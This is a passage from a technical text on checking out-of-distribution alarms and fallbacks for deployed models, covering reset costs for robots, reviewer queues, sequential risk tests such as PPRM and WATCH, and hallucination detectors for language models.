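In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how well different responses to a robot alarm work. They saved a simulated robot's state at intervals, then replayed the rest of the run from each saved state many times with different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. A short script that made the arm pause, release its grip if necessary and pull back raised the number to 34. For a deliberately weakened version of the robot's policy, the same script made recovery less likely.

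They then considered the simplest response, which is to stop and start again. One reset cost 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt cost 0.1. The alarm went off when the arm had hardly moved for a while, at a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms. Their figures for one policy, scaled to 1,000 attempts, show why it did not pay:

- About 137 attempts fail. The monitor catches 121 of them, on average 87 time steps before they would have run out of time, which saves about 11 units in total.
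- About 863 attempts would succeed. Each false alarm among them costs about 1.24 units, for the reset and another attempt.
- The savings therefore cover fewer than nine false alarms, a rate of 1.01%.

The actual false-alarm rate on test data was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a rate of about 3% or less to avoid costing more than never intervening. In the main tests, most monitors scored well on the usual measures of detection, but none was clearly cheaper than never intervening. Sending the alarm to the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not reliably eliminate it. One monitor saved money on a weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

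These penalties suit a robot whose failures only waste time, as in the study, where every failure was a timeout. If a failure could break something or injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting. The false-alarm rate can also be much higher than planned on new tasks. In the study, a monitor that uses the policy's internal features had a threshold set for 5% false alarms but produced 26.5% on held-out tasks.

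Switching to a fallback can help when the fallback is good and the failure would be serious. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a walking robot that changes to a separate balancing controller when its monitor predicts a fall or the prediction is very uncertain. When researchers pushed the robot in simulation, the switch reduced failures at every level of force, most of all when the walking controller had poor sensor data. Under the strongest pushes, a confident prediction came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for an automatic response to soften the fall, but it is too short for a person to review the alarm.

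### When reviewers cannot keep up

A shift tends to affect many inputs at once, so alarms arrive together. In the previous section's example, a detector raised 590 alarms per 10,000 inputs when 1% of inputs were shifted, and 1,400 when 10% were. If every input were shifted, it would raise 9,500, and a review team large enough for a normal day could not review them all.

This problem affected Waymo's self-driving taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and delays in answering some of them added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced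 the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The stopped cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when remote staff deal with each car separately. Stopping is safe for one aircraft on an empty simulated runway, but a fleet that stops in traffic creates a new hazard. The fallback therefore needs to be tested with many alarms at once as well as on single inputs.

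When reviewers are busy, the threshold for sending them a case should rise. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts, which is to send a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose each waiting case costs 0.1 per time step, and the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one case in each step. If no more cases arrive, adding a case to an empty queue costs 0.2 in waiting, and adding one behind nine others costs 2.0. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 10, the break-even error rate is therefore 12% when the queue is empty and 30% when nine cases are waiting. The running example's alarmed inputs have an error rate of 30%, so they would be well worth sending to an idle team but would only break even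 with nine cases already in the queue.

In experiments with question-answering datasets, taking the queue into account mattered when experts were slow, but not when they finished each case before the next arrived. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their rule sends too many cases to experts who make mistakes. They also learn the correct answer only for the cases they send, which limits later checks of the alarm too.

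Alarm fatigue also wastes reviewers' time, but less visibly. In the earlier example, when 1% of inputs are shifted, nine in ten answers that raise an alarm are correct. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving answers unread, and those reviews take up places in the queue without preventing any errors. A manager can check for this by slipping in cases with known errors and measuring what share the reviewers catch. If that share falls during a workday or over several months, fewer and better alarms will probably help more than a reminder to be careful.

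### Repeated switching and overrides

A score that stays close to its threshold can turn the fallback on and off many times. The monitor in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) detected the moments before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, but on unaltered images it gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, even though the warning was active for only 2.6% of the time. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 such runs in the main experiment. But a robot that changed controllers at each warning would do so several times in an ordinary task.

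The usual remedy is to wait for the score to stay high. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a monitor that raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold. If noise pushed 5% of frames over the threshold independently, a 300-frame run would have about 15 high frames but only a 4% chance of three in a row. The benefit is smaller in practice because neighbouring frames are similar. Waiting also delays every true alarm by two frames.

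The system also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. A car that brakes on an alarm may then get steadier images, clear the alarm, speed up and trigger it again. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower score threshold for resuming than for stopping, or by requiring a minimum time in the fallback. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by never switching back. That suits an aircraft that has stopped while taxiing, but not a delivery robot that encounters fog every morning.

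If the system does not return to normal operation automatically, a person has to decide when to resume, and the designers should settle in advance who that is. Anyone on duty should be able to trigger the fallback, because a needless stop is usually a smaller mistake than a missed one, but fewer people should be able to cancel it. Whoever cancels an alarm should judge the input before seeing the model's answer. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were free to overrule the AI, but its wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. The log should record every override and the reason for it, so that the tester can later compare the judgments of the people who cancelled alarms with the alarms themselves.

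A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't make some decisions. Stopping a whole fleet, for example, has to be decided by someone who can see all the alarms and has the authority to do it. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

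## Rechecking the alarm with outcomes from deployment

An alarm that passed all its tests can become unreliable after deployment. Engineers may update the model, which changes the mistakes it makes and often the features the detector relies on. If retraining raises the running example's accuracy on alarmed inputs from 70% to 93%, the detector may still flag those inputs, although using the fallback on them is no longer worthwhile.

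The inputs can also change again. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes a model that predicts income from US census survey data. Inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm tested only on South Dakota would look useful but would do harm in DC.

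Finally, the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) altered only the outcomes in a set of 1.37 million loans. Four monitors that used the model's inputs and outputs gave exactly the same readings as before. Detecting this kind of change requires comparing the model's answers with later outcomes.

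### Outcomes that nobody sees

When an alarm triggers the fallback, the system discards the model's answer, and usually nobody learns whether it was right. In the running example, this hides the outcomes of all 1,000 alarmed inputs. If the tester finds a 6% error rate on the other 9,000, the model's overall error rate could be from 5.4% to 15.4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for such limits. The tester also can't tell whether the alarm is still worth acting on, because that depends on the hidden outcomes.

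Leaving out cases whose outcomes are hidden can be badly misleading. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions such as loans, where a lender sees repayment outcomes only for accepted applicants. It gives an example in which all the outcomes the decision-maker sees are identical.

If the correct answer can still be learned, the system should record the model's answer even when it uses the fallback, so that the tester can later compare the model's answer with the correct one. The reviewer should judge the case before seeing the recorded answer.

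The problem is harder when the fallback changes the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients and the appointments work, fewer of those patients return, and the model's warnings look less accurate than they were.

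One remedy is to randomise the response with known probabilities. For example, the system might use the model's answer in a random 5% of cases that trigger the alarm and count each of those outcomes 20 times. This works only if every kind of case could receive each response, and it is acceptable only if a failure does little harm. For a robot, engineers can instead replay the saved state in simulation, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did.

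Feng and colleagues simulated 12 versions of the hospital example in which patients' risk suddenly rose. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when it affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients who received the rarer treatment, and slowed it when the change affected those who received the more common one. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the best one checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup.

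That monitor compares predictions with outcomes among patients who received the same treatment, so it can also work without randomising treatment. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), shows that these comparisons are valid if clinicians' treatment choices depend only on recorded information, or if the bias in those choices stays constant over time.

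### How many answers to check

Checking every answer is usually too expensive, so the tester labels a random sample from the alarmed inputs and another from the silent ones. To measure a failure rate $p$ to within $\pm w$ with 95% confidence, each sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

labels. Measuring the 30% error rate on alarmed inputs to within 5 points takes about 323 labels. Measuring the 6% rate on silent inputs to within 2 points takes about 542. The formula needs a guess at $p$, for which the last measured rate will do. If there is none, $p = 0.5$ gives the largest sample that could be necessary.

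The two samples cover different shares of their groups, so the tester has to weight each label by the number of inputs it represents.

| Group | Inputs | Labels | Failures found | Inputs per label | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,000 | 323 | 97 | 3.1 | 300 |
| No alarm | 9,000 | 542 | 33 | 16.6 | 548 |

The estimated error rate is 848 in 10,000, or 8.5%, close to the true 8.4%. Without weights, the 130 failures among 865 labels would give an estimate of 15%. By the weighted estimates, the alarm catches about 35% of the failures. The tester can't estimate this share without labels on inputs that didn't trigger the alarm.

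Sampling the alarmed inputs more heavily loses almost no precision in the overall error rate here. A plain random sample of 865 inputs would estimate that rate about equally well, to within 1.9 points. But it would contain only about 87 alarmed inputs, so the interval for their error rate would widen from 5 points either way to nearly 10.

Splitting the labels among too many small groups makes the accuracy estimate worse. Choi and colleagues sorted a language model's answers to 8,000 exam questions by stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, and by 2.46 points when the number was proportional to group size. Most answers fell into a few groups, so equal numbers put too many labels in the small ones. The confidence did not need to be calibrated, because it was used only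 to form the groups.

When failures are very rare, the tester can save labels by sampling suspicious inputs more often within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) test this method in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On a digit classifier with a 1% error rate, estimates from 100 labels chosen this way had about a ninth of the mean squared error of plain random sampling. On a photograph classifier with a 19% error rate, the method reduced the mean squared error by only about a third. Inputs with a low sampling rate have large weights, so one unexpected failure among them can change the estimate a lot. Unequal sampling can therefore be worse than plain random sampling if the score used to choose inputs predicts failure poorly.

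Labels may also arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. The first labels to arrive are often atypical. A borrower can default in the third month, but nobody can record full repayment until the loan ends, so early outcomes exaggerate the default rate. It is safer to wait until all the sampled loans from a given month have reached the same age.

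### The problem with repeated looks

The sample-size formula assumes a single test. Someone who tests each month's new labels at the 5% level for a year has a 46% chance of wrongly concluding at least once that the error rate has changed. Pooling all the labels so far lowers that chance, but ten evenly spaced tests of the growing pool still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive, and with unlimited tests a false positive is certain.

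A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the looks. Each look's share can shrink with the square of its number, which keeps the total at 5% however long monitoring lasts. The tenth look then gets only 0.03%, and a test this strict misses real changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this correction gives wider intervals than a method designed for continuous monitoring. The correction treats every look as a new test, although successive looks share most of their data.

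### The running-risk test

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times together with a chosen probability. The tester can look after every label and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. The quantity they follow is the running risk, the average expected loss over all labelled inputs so far:

$$\bar R_t = \frac1t \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}[\ell_i].$$

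The loss $\ell_i$ can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct answer, or any other bounded measure, such as the Brier score. The test goes as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound $U_0$ on the risk before deployment, from a labelled test set.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable rise in risk.
3. After each new label, or each batch, update the lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk.
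4. Report a harmful shift when $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$.

If $U_0$ and the sequence $L_t$ each have a 2.5% chance of failing, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever reporting a harmful shift when the running risk has stayed within the tolerance. In the running example, a test set of 10,000 with an 8.4% error rate gives an upper bound of about 9.8% on the error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the tester reports a harmful shift once the lower bound on the running error rate passes 14.8%.

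The guarantee requires independent losses within a known range, but it holds however the inputs drift. The labeled inputs must also represent the inputs of interest, so reviewing only those that triggered the alarm is not enough. To monitor an alarm, the tester can run one test on failures among inputs that did not trigger it and another on correct answers among inputs that did. If the break-even failure rate is 10%, the fallback is no longer worth using once more than 90% of the answers that triggered the alarm are correct. Allowing each test a 2.5% chance of a false report keeps the total chance within the 5% limit.

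In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in error. Only shifting and distorting the digits consistently raised the network's error by that much, although people would probably find these the easiest of the corrupted digits to read. In another experiment, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs gave a set of possible labels for each image. Only the strongest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label more often than the tolerance allowed.

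A running average can react slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the error rate stays at 8.4% for 10,000 labels and then jumps to 30%. The true running risk passes 14.8% only after about 4,200 more labels. If the jump comes after 1,000 labels instead, it takes about 420 more.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every step and reports a change when any of the tests does. It reacts faster because the newest tests contain no old data, but its guarantee is weaker because it only limits how often false alarms occur on average, and one will eventually occur. If each test has a false-alarm chance of $\delta$, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. At $\delta = 0.05$ that is only 20 steps, so the tester needs a much smaller $\delta$.

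### Using the detector to decide when to label

The number of labels needed also depends on how much the risk has risen. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay gets longer as the rise gets smaller. For a failure limit $\tau$ and a new failure rate $r$, Cao gives the approximate number of labels as

$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)}, \qquad h(r) = r\log\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\tau},$$

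where the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ inputs is at most $m/A$. With a limit of 10% and $A = 100{,}000$, it takes about 75 labels to detect a rise to 30% and about 940 to detect a rise to 15%.

If the tester always labels 1% of inputs, collecting 75 labels takes 7,500 inputs. An OOD detector can shorten the wait by triggering full labelling when the inputs change, so that collecting 75 labels takes about 75 inputs after the trigger. Cao proves that if a rule decides when to label from past labels alone, the wait is, in the worst case, about $1/b$ inputs longer than this, where $b$ is the labelling rate in normal conditions. At a 1% rate, the extra wait is about 100 inputs.

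In this role, the detector only decides when to collect labels, and a change in the inputs can never count as evidence of harm. A benign shift may still waste money by triggering the collection of nearly every label. The detector also misses a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. Cao therefore combines it with a second rule that collects labels in bursts, continuing while failures are frequent and pausing otherwise.

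### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A second model can also help by guessing the labels that nobody has time to check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct a larger number of guesses. At each step, their method, PPRM, estimates the risk as

$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat R_{\text{true}} - \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

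The first term is the average loss on unlabelled inputs, computed with the guessed labels. The bracket measures how far off the guesses are by comparing true and guessed losses on the same labelled inputs. The constant $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 12% on 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 100 answers with true labels, they give 13%, but the true rate is 17%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 12 + (17 − 13) = 16%. This estimate is right on average over repeated samples, however bad the second model is. If the second model's labels are good, the losses computed from them rise and fall with the true losses, so the estimate varies less than one based on the 100 true labels alone.

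PPRM puts these estimates into the running-risk test and keeps the test's false-alarm guarantee. It requires a bounded loss and at least one true label per step, and the labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution. They don't if reviewers label only inputs that raise an alarm. The method can adjust $\eta$ over time, but only based on earlier steps.

The researchers tested PPRM with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. They gradually added noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier's input images, and the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method with no deployment labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When a small language model received harder questions from step 200, the risk crossed the limit at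 step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

At one true label per step, PPRM used 30 to 40 fewer labels, which shortened the delay by 12% to 20%. A better second model shortened the delay further. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. But PPRM can be slower than using true labels alone, because its estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. This wider range loosens the confidence bounds, so the second model's guesses have to reduce the variance enough to make up for it.

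Choi and colleagues found similar limits with a different way of correcting a second model's judgements. Of 56 pairings of a language model with a judge, only six could reduce the number of human labels needed. In one pairing the judge was right 84% of the time, but correcting its mistakes would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them without being good at finding errors.

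### WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) look for a change in how well predictions fit their outcomes, adjusting for mild changes in the inputs. They give each new case a conformal p-value, computed as in the threshold procedure but from the size of the prediction error. A small p-value means an unusually large error.

If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method bets against this with imaginary money. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by $1 - (p - 0.5)$, which is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for one of 0.9. If the p-values are evenly spread, no betting strategy is expected to make a profit, and the chance that the money ever grows by a factor of $c$ is at most $1/c$. An alarm set at 100 times the starting sum therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row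 would trigger it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas criticised earlier versions of such bets because they reacted similarly to slow drift whether it was harmful or benign. WATCH reduces the problem by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If younger patients start to arrive, for example, WATCH compares the model's errors on them mainly with its errors on younger patients in the calibration set. A second classifier estimates the weights, which are density ratios between new and old inputs. A second monitor checks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change, and the two monitors together suggest a cause.

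| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild input shift, handled by reweighting |
| Change | Alarm | Input shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No change | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

The middle diagnosis is the least certain because the inputs and the relation may both have changed, or the second classifier may have estimated the weights badly.

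Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign shift in medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 cases. The prediction ranges contained the true value more often after the shift, but a standard betting test still raised an alarm. Their method, WATCH, adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate brightening, but did when 70% of the images had the strongest brightening.

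They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and counted the cases until each method raised an alarm. In the first two columns of results, the methods are set to have a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the last two, the methods restart and are set to average 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Running-risk test | WATCH, restarting | Risk test, restarting |
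|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bicycle hire | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH was three to five times faster than the running-risk test, but most of that advantage disappeared when both methods could restart. Much of the original difference probably arose because a running average reacts slowly. WATCH also tests for something different. Its alarm means that the errors no longer follow the expected pattern, so the tester still has to measure whether the failure rate has risen above the tolerance.

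WATCH needs the true outcome of each case it tests, so it suits a random sample of labelled cases better than the full stream. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory by adding the assumption that a new case may depend on the earlier cases but not on their order. The correction does not affect the input-shift setting in their experiments.

### When to revise the alarm

A detected change is a reason to look more closely, and the tester can then use the labelled samples to find what to fix. Every model update requires a full recheck, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

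| Finding on current labels | Action |
|---|---|
| The score still ranks failures well, but the failure rate at the threshold is no longer at break-even | Move the threshold |
| The score still ranks failures well, but the calibration gap has changed | Recalibrate the confidence |
| The score ranks failures worse than before, or flags many inputs that the model now handles well | Refit the detector |
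| A refitted detector adds nothing to confidence, or acting on it costs more than it saves at every threshold | Retire the alarm |

Moving the threshold is the easiest of these changes, and it is often enough when the share of shifted inputs or the cost of the fallback has changed.

Refitting the detector can hide model failures. If engineers add last month's foggy images to the detector's reference data without changing the model, the detector will stop flagging fog while the model keeps failing on it. New reference data should therefore come from conditions in which the model performs well on labeled data. The limit on the failure rate should also stay fixed, because resetting it to the current rate after each decline would allow performance to get steadily worse.

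Retiring an alarm takes more evidence than adjusting it. Suppose the true error rates are 7% with an alarm and 6% without. With 100 labels in each group, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 7 points either way, so a useful alarm could easily appear useless. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 1,170 labels per group.

Engineers can also revise a system too often. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that estimates risk from audited labels and chooses a response based on how much of its remaining budget each option would use. After a major intervention, it must wait before making another. The wait gives labels from the revised system time to arrive, so engineers don't react twice to the same failures.

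Each revision needs a new random sample, drawn after the change, from both alarmed and silent inputs. The labels that prompted the revision cannot also show that it worked, because an unusually bad month is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything. The sequential test should also restart with each revision, because its earlier losses came from the old system.

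## Running the check on language models

Testers can check a language model's out-of-distribution alarms the same way they check an image classifier's, by giving each input a detector score, marking the inputs where the model fails and seeing whether those inputs score higher. Every part of this is harder with text. The training data is vast and usually secret, so nobody can say exactly which prompts are familiar. Answers are free text and may contain dozens of separate claims. Judging whether an answer is correct often takes a second model, which also makes mistakes.

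### What counts as familiar

Even with public training data, no clear line separates familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, because how familiar a prompt looks depends on the length of the phrases checked. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looked up phrases from question datasets in an open training corpus. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, only 0.03% of two-token sequences were missing from the corpus, but 32% of five-token sequences were.

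When the training data is secret, researchers often use perplexity instead. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the perplexity of a statement closely tracked how often its phrases occurred in the training data of OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Perplexity is still an imperfect substitute for this frequency, because a list of random digits has a high perplexity however many such lists the model has seen.

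A tester can also measure how far a prompt is from earlier prompts on which the model's accuracy is known. This helps the tester judge whether the earlier accuracy figures still apply, although it does not establish whether the prompt is OOD in the strict sense. Safety classifiers and other models fine-tuned for one task are easier to test, because their developers have the fine-tuning data and can measure distance from it directly.

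### Grading free text

If each claim in an answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. Any score that rises with length will therefore seem to predict failure. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found this effect in answers that models wrote from supplied documents. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores in the study. Among answers of similar length, the count predicted failure little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. The tester should include length as a baseline and compare scores among answers of similar length.

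Splitting an answer into claims helps, but the way the claims are combined affects which answers count as errors. In one of the study's tasks, a model checks each claim in a long answer against Wikipedia. The answer's grade is an F1 score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. A grade below 0.5 counts as an error. An answer with five claims, all supported, gets 0.27 and fails, while an answer with 40 claims, 16 of them unsupported, gets 0.67 and passes. This grade suits a test of how informative answers are. A tester who wants to know whether to rely on an answer should grade each claim separately or use only the share that are supported.

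The graders that need the least computation compare words. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, is above 0.3. The wrong answer "Mount Everest is 8,611 metres high" would pass, because it scores 0.83 against a reference that differs only in giving the correct height, 8,849. A second language model can detect such an error, but two models may grade the same answer differently. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their grading model with another, the labels for short answers hardly changed. For long answers, the new grader found fewer errors but ranked the answers similarly, so the comparison between uncertainty scores stayed the same.

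A more serious problem arises if the grader also does worse on unfamiliar text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) investigated why language models misgrade mathematics written by students. A probe model gave an average likelihood of 0.11 to steps with human errors and 0.33 to steps with language models' errors. The paper suggests that models may misgrade students' work partly because the reasoning is unfamiliar.

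Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and the grader catches every error. But the grader also marks correct answers as wrong, 5% of them on familiar prompts and 20% on unfamiliar ones. The measured error rates are then 24% and 36%, so an OOD score seems to predict the model's errors when it predicts only the grader's errors. To rule this out, people need to check a random sample of the grades at each level of unfamiliarity.

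### Scores on the prompt and scores on the answer

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats distance from training features, classifiers trained to recognise errors, and disagreement between sampled answers as measures of uncertainty. Only some of these measure how unfamiliar an input is.

| Score | What it measures | OOD score? |
|---|---|---|
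| Perplexity of the prompt | How unlikely the model finds the prompt's wording | Yes, approximately |
| Embedding distance of the prompt | Distance from reference prompts, each represented by a list of numbers | Yes, relative to that reference set |
| Hidden-state distance of the answer | Distance of the answer's internal features from those of reference texts | Yes, but for the answer |
| Token probabilities of the answer | How strongly the model favoured the words it wrote | No, a confidence score |
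| Agreement between samples | How consistent the model's answers are when it answers the prompt several times | No, a confidence score |
| Self-evaluation | The model's probability that its answer is correct, when asked | No, a confidence score |
| Trained probe | A small classifier's estimate, from internal features, of whether a statement or answer is correct | No, an error predictor |

Perplexity appears in two rows under different names because the perplexity of an answer summarizes its token probabilities. A score computed from the prompt alone can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

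The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy. It groups sampled answers by meaning and computes $-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$ over the groups $C_i$. If seven of ten equally weighted answers mean "Paris", two mean "Lyon" and one means "Nice", the entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean "Paris", the entropy is zero, even if the right answer is "Lyon".

### OOD detectors that look for hallucinations

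A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination. It treats the choice of each token as a classification problem in which the classes are all the tokens the model could write next. This lets the researchers apply two detectors developed for image classifiers, NCI and fDBD.

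NCI measures how closely the penultimate features $z$ align with the weights $w$ of the most likely token, after subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the training features:

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w^\top (z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu \rVert}.$$

fDBD measures how far the features would have to move before another token became the most likely. It averages this distance over the $k$ strongest alternatives and divides by $\lVert z-\mu\rVert$. Both scores are then averaged over all the tokens in the answer. Low values suggest an error, so an alarm would use them with the sign reversed.

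The mean of the training features is unavailable for most language models. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, this point is zero. NCI then reduces to the largest logit divided by the length of the feature vector, and fDBD becomes a rescaled gap between the largest logit and the others. Neither score compares the input with training data, so in this form both are closer to measures of confidence than to measures of unfamiliarity. On commonsense questions, the substitute worked better than a mean computed from that task's training questions, with an AUROC of 66.1% against 62.8%.

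The researchers tested the detectors on three reasoning datasets: CSQA (commonsense multiple choice), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (algebra). The table gives failure AUROC in per cent. SelfCheckGPT checks whether sampled answers contradict each other.

| Method | Llama 3B, CSQA | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3B, AQuA | Qwen 7B, CSQA | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
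| Answer perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Self-evaluation | 47.7 | 51.0 | 39.4 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

fDBD beat the best of ten baselines in every column, by 1.0 to 4.5 points, and added less than a millisecond to the 32 it took to write each token. AQuA has only 254 questions, so each AUROC there has a standard error of about 3 points. The methods based on repeated answers used only three samples, which may have held them back. The advantage can also shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

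These are good error predictors for the compute they require, and the experiment shows that formulas from OOD research can help rank errors. It did not vary how familiar the questions were, so it does not show whether a model makes more errors on unfamiliar prompts.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use statistical methods from OOD detection, but not its scores. They collect prompts that the model answers correctly and use them as the calibration set for conformal p-values. A false alarm is therefore an alarm on a prompt that the model can answer, which is a more useful definition than an alarm on a familiar prompt. They compute a p-value for each of several scores, most of which measure agreement between samples, and combine the p-values with a stricter version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With four scores and a 10% false-alarm rate, the limits for the p-values, sorted from smallest to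 largest, are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. The alarm sounds if any of the sorted p-values is at or below its limit.

Combining scores reportedly gave steadier results than using single scores across several models and two question datasets. The guarantee on false alarms can still fail when users start asking about other topics.

### Distance as a predictor of errors

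Well before today's chatbots, researchers asked when question-answering systems should abstain on unfamiliar material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Liu and colleagues credit their perplexity baseline to Ren and colleagues (2023).

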